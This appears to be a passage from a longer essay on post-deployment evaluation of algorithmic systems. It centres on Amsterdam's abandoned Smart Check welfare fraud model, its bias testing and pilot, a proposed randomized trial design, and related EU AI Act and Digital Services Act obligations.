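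The agency's own staff would still have to draw much of the control structure, because they know how the work gets done. The list of losses should come from somebody else, such as the ombudsman working with claimants. If eviction isn't on that list, nobody will have a reason to look for its causes in the remaining steps.

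## Evaluations that measure what happens after deployment

A hazard analysis lists ways a system could hurt people, but someone still has to find out which of them are happening. Most AI tests can't show this because they are run before anyone relies on the model. The housing benefit agency in the invented example might test whether its model finds overpayments, whether it errs equally often for men and women, and whether a red team (people who try to make a system misbehave) can trick it. The model could pass all three tests, none of which involve caseworkers, tenants or landlords, and honest tenants would still lose their flats if a flag stopped their rent money for eight weeks.

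### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the model and its parts, including the training data. Human interaction evaluation studies people using the system, for example whether they trust it too much or whether it works better for some than for others. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment.

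Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model makes factual errors, but whether those errors deceive anyone depends on who reads them and whether the app labels its output clearly. Any damage to public knowledge depends on wider conditions, such as whether there are fact-checkers and news organisations that people trust. The framework is meant for generative AI, but Weidinger and colleagues think it may suit other kinds of AI too, and it fits a fraud score well.

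| Layer | Question about a fraud score | A test that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model flag an honest claim? | Run it on old claims that staff have checked thoroughly |
| Human interaction | Do caseworkers clear the honest people it flags? | Give caseworkers the same files with and without the score |
| Systemic impact | Do more people fall behind on rent or stop claiming? | Compare districts that use the model with districts that don't |

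A good result at one layer of evaluation is weak evidence of a good result at the next. ShotSpotter's alerts could all be accurate and still delay the police on other calls. Some harms can also be detected only across a whole population because they are too small to notice in any one person.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Even the most popular subject, how systems misrepresent or demean groups of people, had large gaps. It had 83 evaluations, but several of the discrimination tests covered only gender or skin colour and left out age, nationality and social class.

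The survey is three years old and covered only what its compilers knew of, so the balance may have improved. But it makes sense that capability tests dominate, because a developer can run one overnight, without asking a welfare office for access or waiting a year to see who gets evicted. Weidinger and colleagues accept that some effects can't be measured directly until a system is in use, and suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies until then.

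### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam ran an unusually thorough evaluation of a welfare model and then abandoned the model. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to do the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

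The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that staff applied the label subjectively.

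#### The first results

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

As with COMPAS, whether the model was biased depends on the measure. These were the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

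| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it considered needless investigations a burden that each group should bear equally.

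The city then ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model's, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Without this baseline, the city could have described the model as biased but couldn't have said whether it was worse than what it would replace.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made serious errors and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. Afterwards the two groups were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But men were still at a disadvantage, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

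In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than a member of staff. It listed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide, and described training and written instructions to keep staff from trusting the model too much. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate the application if the flag seemed justified, and a third would make the final decision.

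#### The council that said no

The city had also consulted the people it planned to score. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other residents, first heard about the project in late 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias results, it advised the city to stop. It argued that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everybody's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

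openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, adds that the council objected to treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control. The developers responded by dropping age and some other variables. They didn't drop the project, and the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. Other advisers did approve, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The elected city council learned of the plan only in the month in which the pilot was due to begin.

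#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones.

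Accounts of the pilot disagree. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city no longer had anything to compare it with. openresearch.amsterdam reports a more favourable official evaluation, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

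The register suggests how the first two accounts might both be true. Before an investigation began, an enforcement officer looked at each application the model had flagged. If that was the main human check, people reviewed the model's choices, but nobody independently screened all the applications. The city would then have had to compare the pilot's results with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

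Some of the failure came from the training data. A model that learns from data in which more than half the cases are suspicious will flag too many people when few are, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging would have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but part of it could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would then mean about 98 wrong flags among them. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

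#### The decision to stop

De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot instead, because the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council endorsed his decision the following April.

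The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If Smart Check had saved as much as the city projected, it would have recovered that in under three months, so the cost alone was no reason to abandon it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, recalls a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

### Designing a better trial

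Amsterdam did several things right, above all in testing its caseworkers and in running a pilot that could fail. A stronger trial would need more applications and a fairer comparison. Suppose several cities pool 21,000 applications and assign them by lottery to three procedures, 7,000 to each. In the first, a model chooses whom to investigate. In the second, caseworkers choose. In the third, nobody does, and staff check only the documents that every applicant has to supply. The cities might get these results:

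| Per 1,000 applications | Model | Caseworkers | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong payments prevented | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Honest people investigated | 80 | 55 | 0 |

The model prevents five more wrong payments than the caseworkers do, but it leads to 25 more needless investigations. The third column lets us ask a harder question, whether preventing 15 wrong payments justified the caseworkers' 55 needless investigations in the first place. If it didn't, a model that does slightly better than the caseworkers isn't worth having either. The lottery also gives all three procedures the same kind of applicants in the same months, which a comparison with earlier years can't do.

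#### Checking people the model did not flag

If investigators look only at flagged applications, they learn nothing about the fraud the model missed, and the next model will train on cases the last one selected. The feedback loop in policing starts the same way. Investigators can fix this by also auditing a random sample of the applications the model didn't flag.

In the example, the model leaves 6,300 of its 7,000 applications unflagged. If auditors check 500 of those and find six that should have been refused, the model probably missed about 76 in total. It prevented 140 wrong payments, so it caught roughly 65% of the applications that should have been refused. Because six is a small number, the true figure for missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 165, so the cities might want a larger audit. The auditors shouldn't see the scores, which could sway them.

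Random audits burden people whom nobody suspects. The cities can limit this by continuing to pay while the auditor reads the file, and by starting with a phone call instead of a home visit.

#### Following people to the end

An honest applicant may give up when the investigator asks for three years of bank statements. The agency then pays nothing, and the withdrawal can look like a prevented fraud in its records. If 10 of the 80 honest people in the first column withdrew and were counted this way, the model would seem to have prevented 30 wrong payments per 1,000 applications instead of 20.

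So the researchers need to stay in touch with everyone the model flags, including those who withdraw, for perhaps a year. They should record how late each payment was, whether the applicant appealed or applied again, and whether the agency later reversed its decision.

They should also ask people in all three groups how they are living, including whether they have missed a rent payment or borrowed money for food. Somebody other than the welfare department should collect the answers and report them next to the savings, without merging the two into one score in which a large saving could cancel out a rise in evictions. openresearch.amsterdam lists four goals for the Smart Check pilot: catching more unlawful applications, reducing false positives, reducing bias and making the process easier to explain. These goals are sensible, but a pilot could meet all four while applicants fell further into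 debt.

#### Deciding in advance when to stop

Groot Wassink ended the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. No trial could have met that standard, since any sample leaves some doubt. A usable rule would specify a gap between groups and a degree of confidence. For example, the cities could agree to stop if the data showed, with 95% confidence, that the model wrongly flagged one sex more often than the other, and to go ahead only if the trial was large enough to detect a gap that mattered.

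The second condition is hard to meet. A trial needs about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the earlier example (10% of men against 12.2% of women). That total is four times the size of Amsterdam's pilot, and it is why the cities in the example give each procedure 7,000 applications.

Fixing the rule beforehand protects against a manager who, after four years on a project, is tempted to ask for another 12 months, and against an opponent who keeps looking until a bad week comes along. If someone tests a perfectly fair model at the 5% level after each tenth of the data arrives, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Statistical methods can account for repeated tests, but the cities have to choose one before they start.

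#### Who can halt the trial?

The Participation Council could only advise, and the city continued for more than a year and a half after it said to stop. The alderman who stopped the pilot belonged to the government that was running it. His decision shows that an insider can stop such a project, at least when he answers to an elected council and the country has just had a scandal about the same kind of software. An official under less political pressure might have given de Koning his extra year.

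An ombudsman or a regulator could hold the power to halt the trial instead. An outsider who dislikes the idea might use it on the first day, as de Koning might have expected of the Participation Council. Tying the power to the agreed thresholds would reduce that risk. The ombudsman could halt the trial once the data crossed a limit, and the cities couldn't restart it without new evidence.

Outside evaluators also need the data, which privacy law can prevent them from getting. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a workable arrangement in which journalists wrote their own tests and sent the code to Amsterdam, where officials ran it on the real records and returned only totals. The journalists couldn't check that the city had reported the numbers honestly, and when officials repeated parts of the analysis, they did not get exactly the same results. A regulator with a right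 to inspect the records could verify the results.

Even a trial this careful can't show what happens when every city uses the same model and a person flagged in one city is flagged in all the others. It suits a welfare office better than a social media company, where a ranking change may do harm by changing what publishers write for everyone. Small towns would need to share the work, since few have enough applicants or statisticians.

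### What European law requires

#### Impact assessments

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as "high-risk" some uses of AI that control access to essential public and private services. Public bodies and certain companies will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs.

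This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due in August 2026, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules that summer through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. The rules will now apply to systems such as fraud scores from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

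A draft form for the fundamental rights impact assessment came out on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will try the form on their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

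Campaigners disagree mildly about the final text of the amendments, which lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that deployers could use this as a shortcut and consider only data protection. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, is less worried in its *AI Omnibus*. It had recommended cross-references itself, and notes that deployers must still assess other rights and that some companies had wanted to abolish the requirement. But ECNL also says that data protection assessments are not published and in practice don't fully cover fundamental rights, so EDRi's worry is reasonable.

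A bigger limitation is that the assessment is mostly a forecast. The deployer completes it before using the system and updates it when the deployer believes something has changed. An agency that doesn't track what happens to the people it flags would have no reason to believe that. Amsterdam had done both a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment for Smart Check, but the city could not have learned from either that the bias would reverse, and found out by running the pilot. The final form would be much more useful if it included questions about what deployers will measure after launch and what result would make them stop.

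One amendment does make such measurement easier. To learn whether a model wrongly flags disabled people more often than others, an agency has to know who is disabled, and data protection law treats that information as especially sensitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows deployers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Previously, this permission covered only the providers of high-risk systems.

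#### Audits of the largest platforms

Social media companies come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must each year assess the risks they pose, such as those to elections, children and mental health. The assessment must cover the design of their ranking systems. Platforms must then reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. If such a platform includes AI, the 2026 regulation makes these assessments and audits the first step in examining the AI, but the Commission's AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

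This is closer to evaluation after deployment, since it recurs each year while people are using the product. But the company writes the risk assessment and chooses the auditor, who gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty. A positive verdict means the company met that duty. It doesn't measure how much angrier or sadder the ranking makes people, which the experiments on feeds were meant to measure.

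Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024, but the Commission's own investigations have produced better-known results. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts, although access to data affects whether outsiders can study the ranking. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company had not properly assessed the harm to its users' well-being. Under the second finding, a weak evaluation would itself be an offence, which would give companies a reason to evaluate harm more thoroughly.

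#### Reporting incidents

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory fraud score could qualify. A Council of the EU document listed guidance on this reporting as still in preparation.

Incident reporting works best for events that somebody notices on a particular day, such as a crash. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A wrongly suspended benefit is harder to notice because it looks like any other decision on file, and even a thousand of them can look routine. The provider, which has to report incidents, may be a software company that never hears from claimants. Public incident databases,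 which rely on journalists, tend to miss similar cases.

Regulators could deal with part of this by defining some incidents statistically. An agency might have to report whenever it reverses more than, say, 10% of the suspensions a model triggered in a quarter, even if no single case was remarkable. Agencies would then have a motive to reverse fewer decisions, so regulators would need the random audits as well.

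### Did the tests make a bad idea respectable?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thinks the city should never have built the system it was evaluating. In his view, the city used every tool that "responsible AI" recommends, including the bias test and the human rights assessment, and "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government can legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. In early November 2023, he formally advised the city to stop.

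There is evidence that the tests helped the project move forward. After the reweighting, de Koning took the results as permission to continue: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The city then advertised the model's equal treatment in the public register, and the pilot contradicted that claim within months. IJmker similarly felt that the many protocols had obscured political questions about when profiling is justified.

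De Zwart also objected on technical grounds that reweighting might make the model fair to migrants on average but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Nobody can test every such combination. A group that makes up 2% of the applicants in a pilot of 1,600 has 32 members. At a wrong-flag rate of 10%, about three of them would be wrongly flagged. Doubling that rate would add about three more, far too few to distinguish from chance.

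Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that much of this is equally true of caseworkers. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always maintained this, but she does not see it as a reason to add a computer.

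Chen is right about the standard, and Amsterdam hasn't met it. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times. But caseworkers vary, so an applicant whom one of them distrusts might satisfy another, whereas a model gives the same file the same score every time and in every office that uses it.

The other reply to de Zwart is that testing stopped the system. The first bias results nearly ended it, and the pilot gave Groot Wassink findings he could defend in public, whereas the Participation Council's arguments of principle had not stopped it in 20 months. Rotterdam never ran code to check whether its model singled out vulnerable groups, and it used that model for years. This doesn't fully answer de Zwart, because an alderman in a calmer political climate might have read the same mixed results as a reason to continue. But it suggests that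 Groot Wassink would have had weaker grounds for stopping the system if the city had skipped the tests.

The two sides disagree partly about the order in which things should have happened. The council did not need a pilot to raise its objection about proportionality. That objection rested on a low rate of fraud, which the city could have estimated with a random audit in 2019, and on a judgement about privacy that was for elected politicians to make. If the politicians had debated it then, they might have saved half a million euros or approved the project with clearer limits.

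De Zwart would have preferred the city to build an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The city could test it in the same three-way trial, comparing it with caseworkers and with no outreach. Its false positives would be people who get a letter about money they don't qualify for, which is annoying but much easier to put right than an investigation.
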